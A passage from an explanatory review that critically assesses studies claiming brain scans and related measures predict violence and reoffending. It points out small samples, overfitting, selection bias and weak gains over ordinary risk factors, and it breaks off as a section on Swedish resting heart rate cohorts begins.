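The link with rearrest has much weaker support. The 93 men are the sample from the 2013 study, without three men who had moved too much during their structural scans. This is therefore a sixth analysis of the same 50 or so rearrests. (The 1,332 men are all different people, but they contributed no arrest data.)

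The term "brain age" is a little misleading here, because the researchers predicted rearrest from individual age-related brain components rather than from an estimated age for each man's brain. An algorithm searched the 38 age-related components for those that best separated the 50 rearrested men from the other 43. It selected two volume components, in the temporal pole (the front tip of the temporal lobe) and the inferior temporal gyrus (the lower side of that lobe), and five density components. The researchers then put these into Cox regressions, which gave each component a new weight for rearrest, regardless of its weight for age.

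| Predictors of rearrest | Variation explained (R²) | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| Real age | 0.032 | 405.6 |
| Two volume components | 0.125 | 398.2 |
| Five density components | 0.17 | 399.3 |
| Real age and the 2013 predictors | 0.20 | 340.4 |
| Volume components and the 2013 predictors | 0.252 | 337.2 |
| Volume components, real age and the 2013 predictors | 0.326 | 330.4 |
| Density components and the 2013 predictors | 0.324 | 334.7 |
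| Density components, real age and the 2013 predictors | 0.359 | 332.3 |

The "2013 predictors" are ACC activity and the other predictors from the 2013 study, apart from age. AIC measures how well a model fits, with a penalty for each predictor, and lower is better. The models with AICs of about 400 probably can't be compared with those at about 340, because some men had no psychopathy or drug ratings, and fitting a model to fewer men automatically lowers its AIC. Comparisons within the group near 340 are fairer, and there, replacing real age with brain components improved the AIC by 3 to 6 points.

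Kiehl and colleagues conclude that the brain components explained almost four times as much variation in rearrest as real age did. That comparison favors the brain components for two reasons. Age happened to be a weak predictor in these men (two-tailed p = 0.088). The researchers also chose the components using the rearrests of the same 93 men on whom they then tested them, which can make the components look more predictive than they are. They cross-validated while searching for the components, but the regressions in the table used all 93 men.

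If none of the 19 volume components were related to rearrest, the two that happened to fit best would still explain about 8 percent of the variation on average, by a rough calculation that treats the components as independent. The best five of 19 unrelated density components would explain about 13 percent. The published figures of 12.5 and 17 percent, respectively, are not much higher. The AIC does not correct for this selection because it penalizes a model only for the components it includes, not for those the algorithm tried and rejected.

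The evidence looks stronger for one component, centered on the temporal pole. The rearrested men had lower gray matter density in this component, and the difference (p of about 0.0007) would remain significant after correcting for all 38 components. The evidence for the two volume components is weaker. The paper reports them as significant on one-tailed tests, but two-tailed tests of each on its own would have given p-values of 0.078 and 0.074.

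The claim that real age becomes unnecessary once the model includes brain age doesn't fit the table either. Adding real age to the model with volume components improved the AIC by nearly 7 points, and age was a significant predictor in both of the fullest models. If the components were a more precise measure of age, adding real age should have improved the model very little.

The direction of the effects is puzzling too. In the regression on age, more gray matter in the temporal pole went with being older, and more in the inferior temporal gyrus went with being younger. The rearrested men had less of both. They therefore resembled younger men in one place and older men in the other. (The signs in a regression with 19 overlapping components can be unreliable, so this may not mean much. But it does make it hard to say that the men who reoffended had immature brains.)

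Kiehl and colleagues suggest a different reason why these regions matter. The temporal pole helps people work out what others think and feel, and people with damage there can lose empathy and behave inappropriately. A man with less gray matter there might misjudge other people and make worse decisions. This is plausible, but the study did not test how well the men understood other people.

The researchers acknowledge that asking someone's age is far simpler and cheaper than scanning their brain, but think the extra precision might be worth the cost when the stakes are high, such as when deciding whether to detain dangerous sex offenders after their sentences. The study can't support that use because it measured rearrest for any crime.

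### Brain age in antisocial young people

There is much more data on whether antisocial young people have unusual brain ages. *Brain Age in Conduct Disorder* (2026) pools 14 samples with 1,119 young people with conduct disorder, a diagnosis for persistent aggression, theft and rule-breaking, and 1,183 who develop typically. The researchers did estimate an age for each brain and subtract the person's real age. On average, the estimates were 1.06 years too high for the typical group and about 1.5 years too high for the group with conduct disorder, a figure calculated by weighting the published averages by sample size.

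The antisocial group had slightly older-looking brains, the opposite of what a theory of immaturity would predict. The difference of about half a year is small compared with the standard deviation between individuals, which is about three years. Before adjustment for age, sex or scanner, a random young person with conduct disorder would have an older-looking brain than a random typical one about 54 times in 100.

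The samples differed far more from each other than the two groups did. Typical young people's brains looked almost a year too young in one sample and 5.7 years too old in another. Differences in scanners, participants' ages and recruitment methods could all contribute. A court that compared a defendant's brain age with a norm from another scanner could therefore be wrong by several years, about ten times the average difference between the groups.

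### The amygdala and later violence

In summarizing their results, Kiehl and colleagues also name the amygdala, a small structure deep in the temporal lobe that is important for fear and other emotions. They probably mean temporal-pole components that extend into it, because the components whose labels include the amygdala were not selected for predicting rearrest. Better evidence about the amygdala comes from a long-running study of boys in Pittsburgh. Researchers scanned 56 of the participants as men. Twenty had a history of chronic serious violence, 16 had been seriously violent for a limited period, and 20 had no such history.

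Men with a smaller amygdala had been more aggressive since childhood. They also showed more aggression, violence and psychopathic traits three years after the scan, even after the researchers controlled for earlier levels of the same behavior. That control is an important strength, because an assessor would look at past violence first. But the researchers chose the men for their different histories, so 36 of the 56 had been seriously violent, a far higher share than among men in general. The study shows an association across a group. Predicting individual behavior would require a cutoff fixed in advance and tested on men not selected for their violence.

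### Blood flow in 44 Swedish patients

The Swedish study by Delfin and colleagues, which followed 44 forensic psychiatric patients for about ten years, used resting blood flow in the brain rather than structural measures such as brain age and amygdala volume. The researchers used a *random forest*, an algorithm that builds many decision trees and takes the majority result as its prediction. Each tree is a series of splits, such as whether the patient was under 30 or had a certain personality disorder, learned from a random selection of patients and predictors. The researchers grew 10,000 trees.

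| | Ordinary risk factors | With blood flow in eight regions |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy (95% interval) | 0.64 (0.48–0.78) | 0.82 (0.67–0.92) |
| Reoffenders identified | 10 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Others identified | 18 of 28 | 24 of 28 |
| Scaled Brier score | 0.08 | 0.25 |

The Brier score measures how close the predicted probabilities came to what happened, and on this scaled version 1 is perfect. Every measure improved. The design also avoids the mistake in the coin example, since the researchers chose eight large regions for coverage and kept all of them. But the gain in accuracy amounts to eight more patients classified correctly, six of whom did not reoffend. The two intervals for accuracy overlap between 0.67 and 0.78.

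Nearly all the improvement seems to come from the parietal lobes, toward the top and back of the head, especially the right one. Flow there averaged 102.6 percent of the whole-brain level in patients who reoffended and 106.1 percent in the others. If the values are roughly normally distributed, this measure alone would have an AUC of about 0.82, similar to the whole model's.

Age would explain less than a quarter of the gap in parietal flow between the reoffenders and the other patients. The reoffenders were on average 12 years younger, and flow was higher in older patients, but the correlation between age and flow was only 0.31. Medication doesn't seem to explain the gap either, because adding the patients' drugs to the model raised the AUC only from 0.81 to 0.82.

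Delfin and colleagues suggest that weak parietal activity might mean poorer control over impulses. But they point out that the frontal lobes are at least as important for impulse control, and frontal blood flow did not predict reoffending. Each frontal lobe counted as one region, so averaging may have hidden a difference in a small part of it.

The model with ordinary risk factors could probably have been stronger. It recorded earlier crime only as yes or no, and for 64 percent of the patients the answer was yes. The number of earlier convictions would have distinguished them better. The random forest also did not account for time, so a patient whose follow-up ended after a few months counted the same as one followed for 14 years. The researchers avoided methods that account for time because they had so few patients for so many predictors.

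With 44 patients, 16 of whom reoffended, the study can support the hypothesis that low blood flow in the right parietal lobe is associated with later convictions in forensic patients. It can't establish how large the effect is or whether it applies to violence. The researchers caution against drawing firm conclusions until the work is repeated in a larger sample.

### Connections in the brains of partner-violent men

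Romero-Martínez, Beser and colleagues (2024), in *The role of intimate partner violence perpetrators' resting state functional connectivity*, studied 53 men in Valencia whom courts had convicted of violence against a partner. Before a mandatory treatment program, each man lay in a scanner for nine minutes without doing a task. The researchers divided the brain into 132 regions and measured how closely activity in each pair rose and fell together, which gave more than 8,600 connections per man. They looked for connections that predicted who would drop out of the program and who would reoffend in the year after treatment ended.

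About 10 percent of the men, or roughly five, reoffended according to official records. The model was right 75 percent of the time, while predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right about 90 percent of the time. The model's precision for reoffenders, the share of flagged men who did reoffend, was zero. These figures would fit a test group of 12 men in which the model flagged one man wrongly and missed two reoffenders.

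Romero-Martínez and colleagues still conclude that a connection between the temporal and occipital areas predicted reoffending. It was statistically related to reoffending across the whole group, but this is what one would expect from overfitting with about five reoffenders and thousands of candidate connections. They also see some support for the Swedish findings because the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, appeared in both sets of results. In their study, however, it was related only to the men's scores on a risk questionnaire, not to whether they reoffended.

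The results for treatment were more promising. The model predicted who would drop out with 85 percent accuracy, compared with 73 percent for assuming that every man would stay. Knowing who is likely to quit could help a program keep those men, and a wrong prediction would do much less harm than a wrong prediction of violence.

### A larger sample of women

Edwards (2022), in *Psychosocial and Neuroprediction of Criminal Recidivism*, a dissertation at the University of New Mexico, studied a larger group of 298 female offenders. The most useful predictors other than brain measures were impulsive and antisocial traits, previous time in prison, substance use, education and age. Adding structural and functional brain scans slightly improved prediction. The improvement grew with more sophisticated brain data and came mainly from frontal and parietal regions.

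The parietal result is interesting next to the Swedish one, but the gain from brain data was small. This study had almost seven times as many people as the Swedish study and a better set of ordinary factors, including the women's prison history. Early results often shrink in this way with larger samples and stronger baselines. Kiehl supervised the dissertation, so some of these women may also be among the 248 in Allen's study, in which ACC activity raised the AUC by less than 0.02.

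### A model that sorts known offenders

Some models that sound predictive distinguish between existing groups rather than forecast behavior. Popovic, Wertz and colleagues (2023), in *Patterns of risk*, compared 14 men in a German forensic hospital who had sexually abused children with 15 healthy men of similar age and education. They used a kind of MRI that tracks how water moves along white matter, the nerve fibers that connect brain regions. Using 72 measures, none of which differed significantly between the groups on its own, a support vector machine learned to tell the groups apart.

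The researchers handled the small sample well in the main analysis. They selected features only within the inner part of a *nested* cross-validation and tested each model on men whose data had not been used in the selection. The model identified nine of the 14 offenders and 13 of the 15 healthy men, for a balanced accuracy (the average of the two rates) of 75.5 percent. When the researchers shuffled the labels 5,000 times and retrained the model each time, fewer than 2 percent of the shuffled versions did as well.

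All the offenses had happened before the scans, however, and nobody followed the men afterward. The model classifies a man by whether he resembles the 14 patients or the 15 volunteers. The patients differ from the volunteers in having pedophilia, having acted on it, and living in a locked hospital, and the study can't separate these differences. To find out what distinguishes men who offend, researchers would need a comparison group of men with pedophilia who have never abused a child.

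Popovic and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which standard tools for assessing sexual offenders had a balanced accuracy of only 61 percent, and they hope that brain data could improve on this. But those tools were used for a harder task, predicting which convicted men would offend again. A model that distinguishes patients from healthy volunteers should score higher, even if it can't predict reoffending. The researchers also tested their model on 53 more healthy men and classified 50 of them correctly. This shows that the model rarely flags healthy men, but not that it would detect new offenders, since a model that classified everyone as healthy would have scored 53 out of 53.

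The claim about future risk rests on a follow-up analysis, in which a few forensic ratings, including a professional's judgment of the risk of reoffending, explained 88.5 percent of the variation in the model's scores among the 14 patients. The researchers took less care here than before. They used stepwise regression, which searches a list of predictors for the best ones, and it chose four from about 18 using all 14 men. Choosing from so many predictors with so few men almost guarantees a high figure. One sign of a problem is that the model's score rose with a man's number of previous victims but fell with his rating on a checklist item that also concerns the number of victims.

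### A tablet test with no scanner

Tablet games may be an easier way than brain scans to measure impulsiveness or poor planning. In *Assessing Risk Among Correctional Community Probation Populations*, Haarsma, Davenport and colleagues (2020) gave 730 people on probation or awaiting assessment in Houston a tablet with seven short games. One measures risk-taking by having the player inflate a balloon for points, which are lost if it bursts. In another, an opponent steals the player's money, and the player can waste time punishing him. In a third, a go/no-go game, players tap carrots but not eggplants. The seven games take about half an hour in total, and running them requires no training.

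The researchers checked arrest records for up to two years and found that 126 people, or 17.3 percent, had been arrested again. The best model using only the games had an AUC of 0.66. Adding age, gender and offense type raised it to 0.70. They compared this with published figures for 17 existing tools, which range from 0.63 to 0.78, and concluded that their test does about as well.

These figures may be slightly high. The 0.70 is the best result from 28 combinations of algorithm and feature set. The researchers also seem to have used the full sample to choose the 13 most useful measures from the games before splitting it into training and test groups, which would have leaked information from the test group into the models. Without that selection, the best results were 0.64 for the games and 0.69 with the other information, so the effect was small. This is expected with 730 people, because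 chance patterns are weaker in larger samples. Machine learning added little, since ordinary logistic regression reached 0.68 with the same information as the best model.

The larger problem is that every model included the games, so there is no score for age, gender and type of offense alone. The games add almost nothing if those three would have scored 0.68, but a lot if they would have scored 0.60. The researchers also left out earlier arrests, education and employment because these correlate with race and they wanted a fairer test. That is a reasonable aim, but as a result the study doesn't show whether the games would improve on the records a probation office already has.

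None of the 13 measures appears to come from the go/no-go game. This agrees with the 2013 scanner study, in which the error rate on a similar task did not predict rearrest. Aharoni and colleagues thought that the brain's response to errors might be more informative than the error rate. Researchers could test this by giving the tablet games to people in a scanner study and checking whether ACC activity improves predictions based on the games and criminal record together. The games cost so little that a scan would have to improve predictions considerably to be worth using.

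### Forecasting conduct problems in children

Research on children uses much larger samples. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study has followed thousands of American children since the age of 9 or 10, with scans and regular interviews, so the measurements come before the problems. Berluti, Amormino and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning prediction of conduct problems in children*, used data from 3,517 of these children to predict who would have conduct disorder or oppositional defiant disorder (a pattern of persistent anger and defiance) one, two and three years later. Of the four algorithms they compared, a random forest did best. However, the study predicted diagnoses, and many children who receive them never commit a serious crime.

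Hou, Mortel and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the onset of mental health problems in adolescents*, used the same cohort to forecast which healthy children would develop one of six kinds of mental health problems within two years. They built their models on demographic information, early symptoms and brain scans from 3,236 children, then tested them on another 3,851. Nearly all the studies of offenders lack a separate test like this. But the second group had no brain scans, so this test can only confirm the forecasts that don't depend on them.

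The clearest result for the brain measures themselves comes from *Understanding the development of neural abnormalities in adolescents with mental health problems* (2025), which covers groups with conduct and oppositional problems as well as others, such as anxiety and depression. Even before clinically relevant symptoms began, the brains of children who would develop conduct or oppositional problems differed on average from those of the comparison group, and in a different direction from the brains of children who would become anxious or depressed. The researchers then trained machine-learning models on how the children's brains changed over time, to test whether the changes could identify individuals. Across all types of problem and scan, the average AUC was between 0.45 and 0.52, which is no better than guessing.

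## Brain differences in people already known to be violent or psychopathic

In most studies of brains and violence, researchers scan people who have already been violent or who have high PCL-R scores, scan a comparison group, and report how the two groups' averages differ. Epidemiologists call this a case-control design. It is much easier to carry out than a study of rearrest because it needs no follow-up or later arrest records. Many of the reasons for expecting a scan to predict violence come from these studies.

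### What a comparison of groups leaves out

Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 men will commit a serious violent crime in the next few years. A brain feature is found in 20 percent of those 100 men and in 10 percent of the other 9,900, so it is twice as common in the violent men. But of the 1,010 men who have the feature, only 20, or about 2 percent, will commit such a crime. A test for the feature would also miss 80 of the 100 men who do.

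A case-control study doesn't by itself show how likely a man with a particular brain feature is to be violent, because the researchers decide how many violent and nonviolent men to scan. Suppose they scan 100 of each and find the feature in about 20 of the violent men and 10 of the others. Two-thirds of the men with the feature are then violent, but only because the researchers chose a sample in which half the men were violent.

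The design also can't show whether the brain difference or the violence came first. *Evil's Anatomy*, a 2026 review by Moreno-Jiménez, Olguín Gómez and colleagues, describes a study by Cope and colleagues in which adolescents who had killed someone had brains about 5 percent smaller than those of adolescents who had conduct disorder but had not killed. Nobody had scanned the adolescents before the killings, so Cope and colleagues couldn't tell whether the difference was there from birth or developed later.

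A third factor might also cause both the brain difference and the behavior. Stephane De Brito, the senior researcher on a large study of conduct disorder, suspects that childhood maltreatment plays an important part, but says the causes of the brain differences are still unclear (Medical Xpress, 2024). If maltreatment affects both the brain and later behavior, the two will be correlated even if the brain difference doesn't contribute to violence.

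### Large samples and small differences

De Brito was talking about work by ENIGMA, an international consortium that pools brain scans from many laboratories. *Cortical structure and subcortical volumes in conduct disorder* (Gao and Staginnus, 2024) combined 15 ENIGMA samples, with 1,185 young people with conduct disorder and 1,253 who were developing typically. Earlier studies had scanned an average of about 50 people with the disorder.

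The researchers measured the thickness and surface area of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and the volume of several deeper structures. Surface area here means the area the cortex would cover if it were flattened. The group with conduct disorder had less surface area in 26 of 34 regions and a slightly smaller amygdala, hippocampus, thalamus and nucleus accumbens. Most of these differences remained after adjustment for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or IQ, and they did not vary detectably with sex or age.

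The differences are real but small. Researchers usually express them as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If the values are roughly normally distributed, the AUC can be calculated from *d*, and it is listed in the last column of the table.

| Study | Measure | *d* | Pairs in the right order, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and Staginnus | Surface area, inferior parietal cortex | −0.26 | 57 |
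| Gao and Staginnus | Total surface area | −0.24 | 57 |
| Gao and Staginnus | Thickness, back part of the ACC | 0.16 | 55 |
| Gao and Staginnus | Amygdala volume | −0.13 | 54 |
| Radecki and colleagues | Total surface area | 0.39 | 61 |

A minus sign means that the antisocial group had the lower value. Findings on the amygdala show how results can change as samples grow. The amygdala is central to theories of antisocial behavior, and the Pittsburgh study of 56 men linked a small amygdala to later violence. ENIGMA's much larger sample confirms that the amygdala is smaller on average in conduct disorder, but the difference is so slight that we can infer almost nothing from it about any one child.

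Conduct disorder is also an imperfect stand-in for adult violence. *Larger left hippocampal presubiculum is associated with lower risk of antisocial behavior* reports that nearly half of children with conduct disorder never develop antisocial personality disorder, the adult diagnosis for a lasting disregard of rules and other people's rights. The study found that parts of the left hippocampus were larger in 35 healthy adults with a history of conduct disorder than in 69 comparison adults, and suggests that the extra volume may have protected them. But it had no group whose conduct disorder had developed into the adult diagnosis, so it can't show that the hippocampus is smaller in such people.

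The last row of the table comes from Kiehl's group. In *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men*, Radecki, Maurer and colleagues (2026) analyzed scans of 804 prisoners, compared with 519 people in the main earlier meta-analysis of gray matter in psychopathy. About 90 percent of the men reported having committed a violent crime. The researchers compared the 178 men who scored 30 or more on the PCL-R with the 289 who scored 20 or less.

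The men with high psychopathy had more cortical surface area, both in total and in 65 of 360 regions, and their cortex was no thinner. Adjusting for race and substance use barely changed the result. Based on the earlier meta-analysis, the researchers had expected these men to have less gray matter.

Radecki and colleagues also tested whether cortical structure could predict psychopathy scores, by fitting a model on 644 men and testing it on another 160. Surface area explained about 8 percent of the variation in factor 1, the interpersonal and emotional traits (interval 2 to 13 percent), and thickness explained about 6 percent. This is one of the better tests in the field, but the gain is small in practice. Factor 1 runs from 0 to 16, and guessing the average for everyone would give a typical error of about 3.6 points. Knowing a man's cortical surface area would reduce that to about 3.5.

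The model could not predict factor 2, the impulsive and antisocial traits. That is a problem for neuroprediction, because factor 2 seems to predict reoffending better than factor 1. Cortical structure was also not related to the men's empathy, although a lack of empathy is supposed to be the core of psychopathy. The researchers measured empathy with a questionnaire and note that prisoners may not describe themselves accurately.

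The researchers also found that the patterns in which cortical thickness varied together differed less between the front and back of the cortex in the men with high psychopathy, which they call a compressed gradient. This finding could not be used to assess an individual, because they calculated the gradient from correlations across many men and no single man has a score on it.

### Why the direction changes

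The greater surface area in psychopathic prisoners is hard to reconcile with the smaller surface area in young people with conduct disorder. *Associations between life-course-persistent antisocial behaviour and brain structure*, a study of a birth cohort representative of the general population, also found less surface area across much of the cortex in people whose antisocial behavior had lasted from childhood into adulthood.

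Both results could be right, because the comparison groups differ. The cohort study compared persistently antisocial people with the rest of the population, while the prison study compared offenders with other offenders. Perhaps offenders tend to have less surface area than other people, but cold and manipulative offenders have more than other offenders. ENIGMA complicates this explanation. Young people with conduct disorder who had callous and unemotional traits, the closest childhood counterpart of factor 1, differed from typical young people in more places than those with conduct disorder who lacked these traits, and most of the differences in ENIGMA were reductions in surface area.

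Age might matter too. Moreno-Jiménez and colleagues cite work in which children under 12 with psychopathic traits had more gray matter than usual, while people 17 or older with such traits had less. But ENIGMA, whose participants were 7 to 21 years old, found no sign that the brain differences in conduct disorder changed with age.

Whatever the explanation, anyone using surface area to judge risk would need to know which comparison applies, because a large surface area would count toward psychopathy inside a prison but against persistent antisocial behavior outside it. There was a similar problem in the error-monitoring studies, where the effect in women was the reverse of the effect in men.

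### What small samples do to a correlation

Much of the confusion probably comes from sample size. Suppose the true correlation between the size of a brain region and violence is 0.10, roughly equivalent to a *d* of 0.20. If many teams each scanned 25 people, 95 percent of the teams would get a correlation between −0.31 and 0.48. If each team scanned 800 people, 95 percent would get one between 0.03 and 0.17.

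Small studies are more misleading if journals publish mainly significant results. With 25 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 in either direction to be significant at the usual threshold. If the true correlation is 0.10, only about 7 in 100 teams would get a significant result, and all of them would overstate the size of the correlation at least fourfold. About one in ten of those results would also point in the wrong direction. A team would need about 780 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the true correlation.

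Samples in this field have usually been small. *Evaluating and reformulating the developmental taxonomic theory of antisocial behaviour* describes one of the first structural studies of conduct disorder, in which Kruesi and colleagues found less gray matter in the temporal lobes of boys with the disorder than in a comparison group. Each group had ten boys, and the groups also differed in IQ.

Comparing the extremes of a sample can make differences easier to detect, but it leaves out the people in the middle. Radecki and colleagues used this approach, which excluded 337 of their 804 men from the comparison. The resulting difference describes the two ends of the scale, while a parole board also has to decide about the men in the middle.

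### Pooling the prefrontal studies

The meta-analysis *The analysis of the prefrontal cortex and its facilitator role of violence* (Romero-Martínez, Sarrate-Costa and Moya-Albiol, 2026) reviewed 86 articles on the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes, in adults with a history of violence. Where articles reported correlations between violence and a brain measure, such as volume or blood flow, it pooled them in the hope that the errors of small individual studies would cancel out.

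| Prefrontal region | Studies | People | Pooled correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbitofrontal, all studies | 6 | 149 | −0.29 (−0.66 to 0.19) |
| Orbitofrontal, without one outlier | 5 | About 100 | −0.51 (−0.63 to −0.37) |
| Dorsolateral (upper outer side) | 4 | 320 | −0.27 (−0.38 to −0.16) |
| Dorsomedial (upper inner side) | 4 | 122 | −0.49 (−0.59 to −0.36) |

The pooled orbitofrontal correlation was not significant across all six studies, and the result became strong only after one outlier was removed. In that study, by Hoptman and colleagues, men with schizophrenia who had a larger left orbitofrontal cortex tended to be *more* aggressive (a correlation of 0.48). An outlier can mean that a study is faulty, but in a set of six it may also mean that the relationship differs between groups of people.

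The pooled analysis also left out studies that had not published a correlation. One of these, by Leutgeb and colleagues, found that violent prisoners with a larger orbitofrontal cortex were at *higher* risk of violent reoffending. Two others found no relation between prefrontal gray matter and aggression, and a fourth found the expected negative correlation. Most of these studies would have weakened the result if included.

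The published statistics for the dorsolateral region are consistent only if the researchers pooled eight correlations, although they count four studies. Some of the extra correlations may come from a twin study, for which the review lists separate correlations for the first and second twin of each pair. If so, the correlations would not all be independent, because twins have similar brains, and the true interval would be wider than the published one.

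A correlation of −0.51 would mean that one region accounts for about a quarter of the variation in violence. In the 804 prisoners, 360 regions together accounted for 8 percent of the variation in factor 1 and no detectable variation in factor 2. Although the outcomes differ, it is hard to believe that a single region accounts for so much more in a sample of about 100 people. Romero-Martínez and colleagues rated 68 percent of the studies as having a moderate risk of bias and 10 percent as having a high risk. Only a few of the studies had 50 or more people in each group.

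### Null results that reviews leave out

Most readers learn about this research from reviews, but reviews of structural MRI studies of psychopathy have underreported null results, meaning those where the researchers found no significant difference or correlation. Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?*, compared 38 original studies, which reported 791 results, with 45 reviews and meta-analyses, which mentioned 1,001 (many results appear in more than one review). They found that 64 percent of the results in the original studies were null, compared with only 9 percent of those in the reviews.

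Laakso and colleagues measured the hippocampus slice by slice and ran 40 tests, of which 38 found nothing. A later review by Bassarath cited only two results from the study, both positive. Reviews that recommended using brain findings in court or in treatment were no more accurate than purely theoretical ones.

The two percentages aren't perfectly comparable. Neighboring slices of the hippocampus are very similar, so a reviewer might reasonably sum up 38 null results in one sentence, and Jalava and colleagues' method would then count fewer nulls. But reviewers who were only being brief would shorten the positive results too, so brevity alone is unlikely to explain the drop in the null share from 64 percent to 9. Leaving out the one study that contributed 312 of the 791 results raised the 64 percent figure to 68.

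Psychopathy may still be related to brain structure despite the critique by Jalava and colleagues. If there were no connection, about 5 percent of unbiased tests should come out positive, but 36 percent did. Selective publication could account for part of the excess, but perhaps not all of it. *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* concludes that psychopathy is associated with abnormalities in the limbic and paralimbic systems, the regions most involved in emotion. That may be true on average, but Jalava and colleagues undermine the impression that the abnormalities appear consistently, as a court would need them to.

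Some researchers who do this work partly agree. Radecki, Kiehl and colleagues write that earlier structural studies of psychopathy have limited replicability, partly because their samples were small.

### Comparing one brain with a growth chart

Normative modeling works like a pediatric growth chart for the brain. Researchers use a very large reference sample to work out the usual range of each brain measure at each age, then calculate how far one person falls from the average. This can show that violent people differ from the norm in different ways, which group comparisons can hide.

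Haukvik, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *Individual-level deviations from normative brain morphology in violence, psychosis, and psychopathy*, applied charts that other researchers had built from about 59,000 people to four groups of Norwegian men: 38 violent men with schizophrenia or a related disorder, 20 violent men without psychosis, 138 nonviolent patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder, and 196 healthy men. The researchers counted a value as extreme if it was more than two standard deviations from the average for the man's age.

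Nearly 90 percent of the violent men with schizophrenia had at least one extreme value, but extreme values are also common in healthy people because the charts cover more than 300 measures per man. On average, healthy men had extremely low surface area in about two of 148 cortical regions, compared with about four for the violent men with schizophrenia and between four and five for both the violent men without psychosis and the nonviolent patients. The number of extreme values therefore doesn't separate violent patients from nonviolent ones.

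The violent men did not share a pattern either. The researchers had expected deviations in the amygdala, the hippocampus, the orbitofrontal cortex and the ACC. Among the 38 violent men with schizophrenia, the most common low value was in a fold on the underside of the brain, in a part that helps process vision, and only five men had it. Even if low values were scattered at random, the chance of finding five such men in at least one region would be about one in three, by a rough calculation that treats the regions as independent.

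When Haukvik and colleagues compared violent and nonviolent patients, they found a difference only in the choroid plexus, which makes the fluid around the brain, and it was significant only under their most lenient statistical correction. PCL-R scores were not significantly related to any deviation. The researchers see the mismatch with their predictions as illustrating how the method captures differences between individuals. That may be right, but a simpler reading is that the predicted pattern wasn't there.

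Normative modeling still has an advantage for forensic work, since it gives a result for each person and not only for a group. But to estimate a person's risk, an assessor would need to know how often people with the same deviations go on to be violent. This study couldn't provide that, because the men were scanned after their violence and few of them had the same deviations.

### Drugs, prison and the people nobody scans

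Violent offenders differ from healthy volunteers in many ways that affect the brain. In the Norwegian study, the violent men with schizophrenia had an average IQ of 94, compared with 114 for the healthy men. They scored far higher on a questionnaire about drug problems, and they took about 50 percent more antipsychotic medication than the nonviolent patients. Haukvik and colleagues did not correct their models for drug use or the men's total past medication, though they acknowledge that both could have changed the men's brains.

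The best way to account for drug use is to include people with and without drug problems among both the violent offenders and the non-offenders. Romero-Martínez and colleagues describe a study by Schiffer and colleagues that did this and found no difference in prefrontal gray matter between offenders and non-offenders. Each of the four groups had only 12 to 14 men, so the study could easily have missed a small difference. Researchers can instead adjust for drug use statistically, but if a brain difference makes a man impulsive, and impulsiveness leads him to both drugs and violence, the adjustment will hide some of the real effect.

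Prison is another confound, since inmates live for years with stress, poor sleep and little to do. Comparing prisoners with other prisoners, as Radecki and colleagues did, mostly removes it. According to Moreno-Jiménez and colleagues, Sajous-Turner and colleagues did the same in 2019, comparing offenders who had killed, offenders who had been violent without killing, and minimally violent offenders. Those who had killed differed from the other two groups in gray matter in several prefrontal regions, but those two groups did not differ from each other. If these differences marked violence in general, the violent offenders who had not killed, whose crimes included kidnapping and domestic violence, should have shown some of them too.

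The most severely ill or aggressive men in the Norwegian prisons and hospitals could not take part, because they were unable to consent or because it would have been unsafe. Radecki and colleagues excluded 105 of their 912 men because of poor scans. Movement is a common cause of poor scans, and men who move may well be more impulsive than those who lie still. The research therefore probably underrepresents the people for whom a court would most want a forecast.

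### Damage to the frontal lobes

Brain injuries provide a different kind of evidence, because when a person's conduct changes after an injury, the damage clearly came first. The most famous case is Phineas Gage, a worker who survived an 1848 accident in which a metal rod went through his frontal lobe. He became impulsive and uninhibited, with less empathy and poorer judgment. Surgeons around 1900 nevertheless reported that people and monkeys could lose prefrontal tissue without much change in behavior or intelligence. Later work showed that such damage disrupts planning, flexibility and the ability to foresee consequences.

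Single cases can't show how often brain injury leads to violence. The best numbers come from a long study of 1,221 Vietnam veterans with penetrating head injuries, which Moreno-Jiménez and colleagues summarize. Up to 14 percent of those with frontal lobe injuries got into fights or damaged property, compared with 4 percent of men without injuries. The link was strongest for damage to the orbitofrontal cortex.

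This effect is larger than almost any found in studies of uninjured brains, and the men were injured in the war, not through their own violence. But at least 86 percent of the men with frontal injuries did not get into fights or damage property, and some of those who did may never have committed a serious crime. A judge who predicted violence from a frontal injury alone would be wrong far more often than right.

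Injuries can't explain most violence either, since most violent people have no obvious brain damage. Romero-Martínez and colleagues describe an early study that reported frontal dysfunction in about 65 percent of a group of murderers sentenced to death. The researchers relied mainly on a combination of psychological tests, EEG and MRI, and not all the men they classified this way had damage in a particular part of the prefrontal cortex. Doing badly on a planning test is much more common than having frontal lobe damage, and can have many other causes.

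The evidence doesn't strongly support interpreting a slightly small brain region in an uninjured person as a mild version of a damaged one. Veterans with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower inner part of the frontal lobes, were more violent than those with injuries elsewhere. But Romero-Martínez and colleagues found no major difference in the volume of that region between uninjured violent people and others, except in patients who had both borderline and antisocial personality disorders.

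## Population cohorts on resting heart rate and fear conditioning

In a population cohort, researchers measure everyone born in a certain place or period while they are young, then track who offends. This avoids two weaknesses of case-control studies, because the measurement comes before the offending and the sample includes the people who never offend.

Scanning hundreds of thousands of people would be extremely expensive, so the largest cohort studies measure heart rate and blood pressure instead, which a nurse can do in minutes with an arm cuff. Both depend on the autonomic nervous system, which controls involuntary functions. Its sympathetic branch speeds up the heart, while its parasympathetic branch slows it down and dominates at rest. Psychologists describe people with slow heart rates and low blood pressure as having low *autonomic arousal*, and some think that low arousal makes crime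 more likely.

### Swedish men at the army medical

Until about 2010, Sweden required nearly all men to attend an army assessment at about age 18, where staff measured their heart rates after they had lain down for five to ten minutes. Latvala, Kuja-Halkola and colleagues (2015), in *A Longitudinal Study of Resting Heart Rate and Violent Criminality*, linked these measurements to the national crime register for 710,264 men. Over an average follow-up of 18 years, courts convicted 40,093 of them (5.6 percent) of a violent crime.

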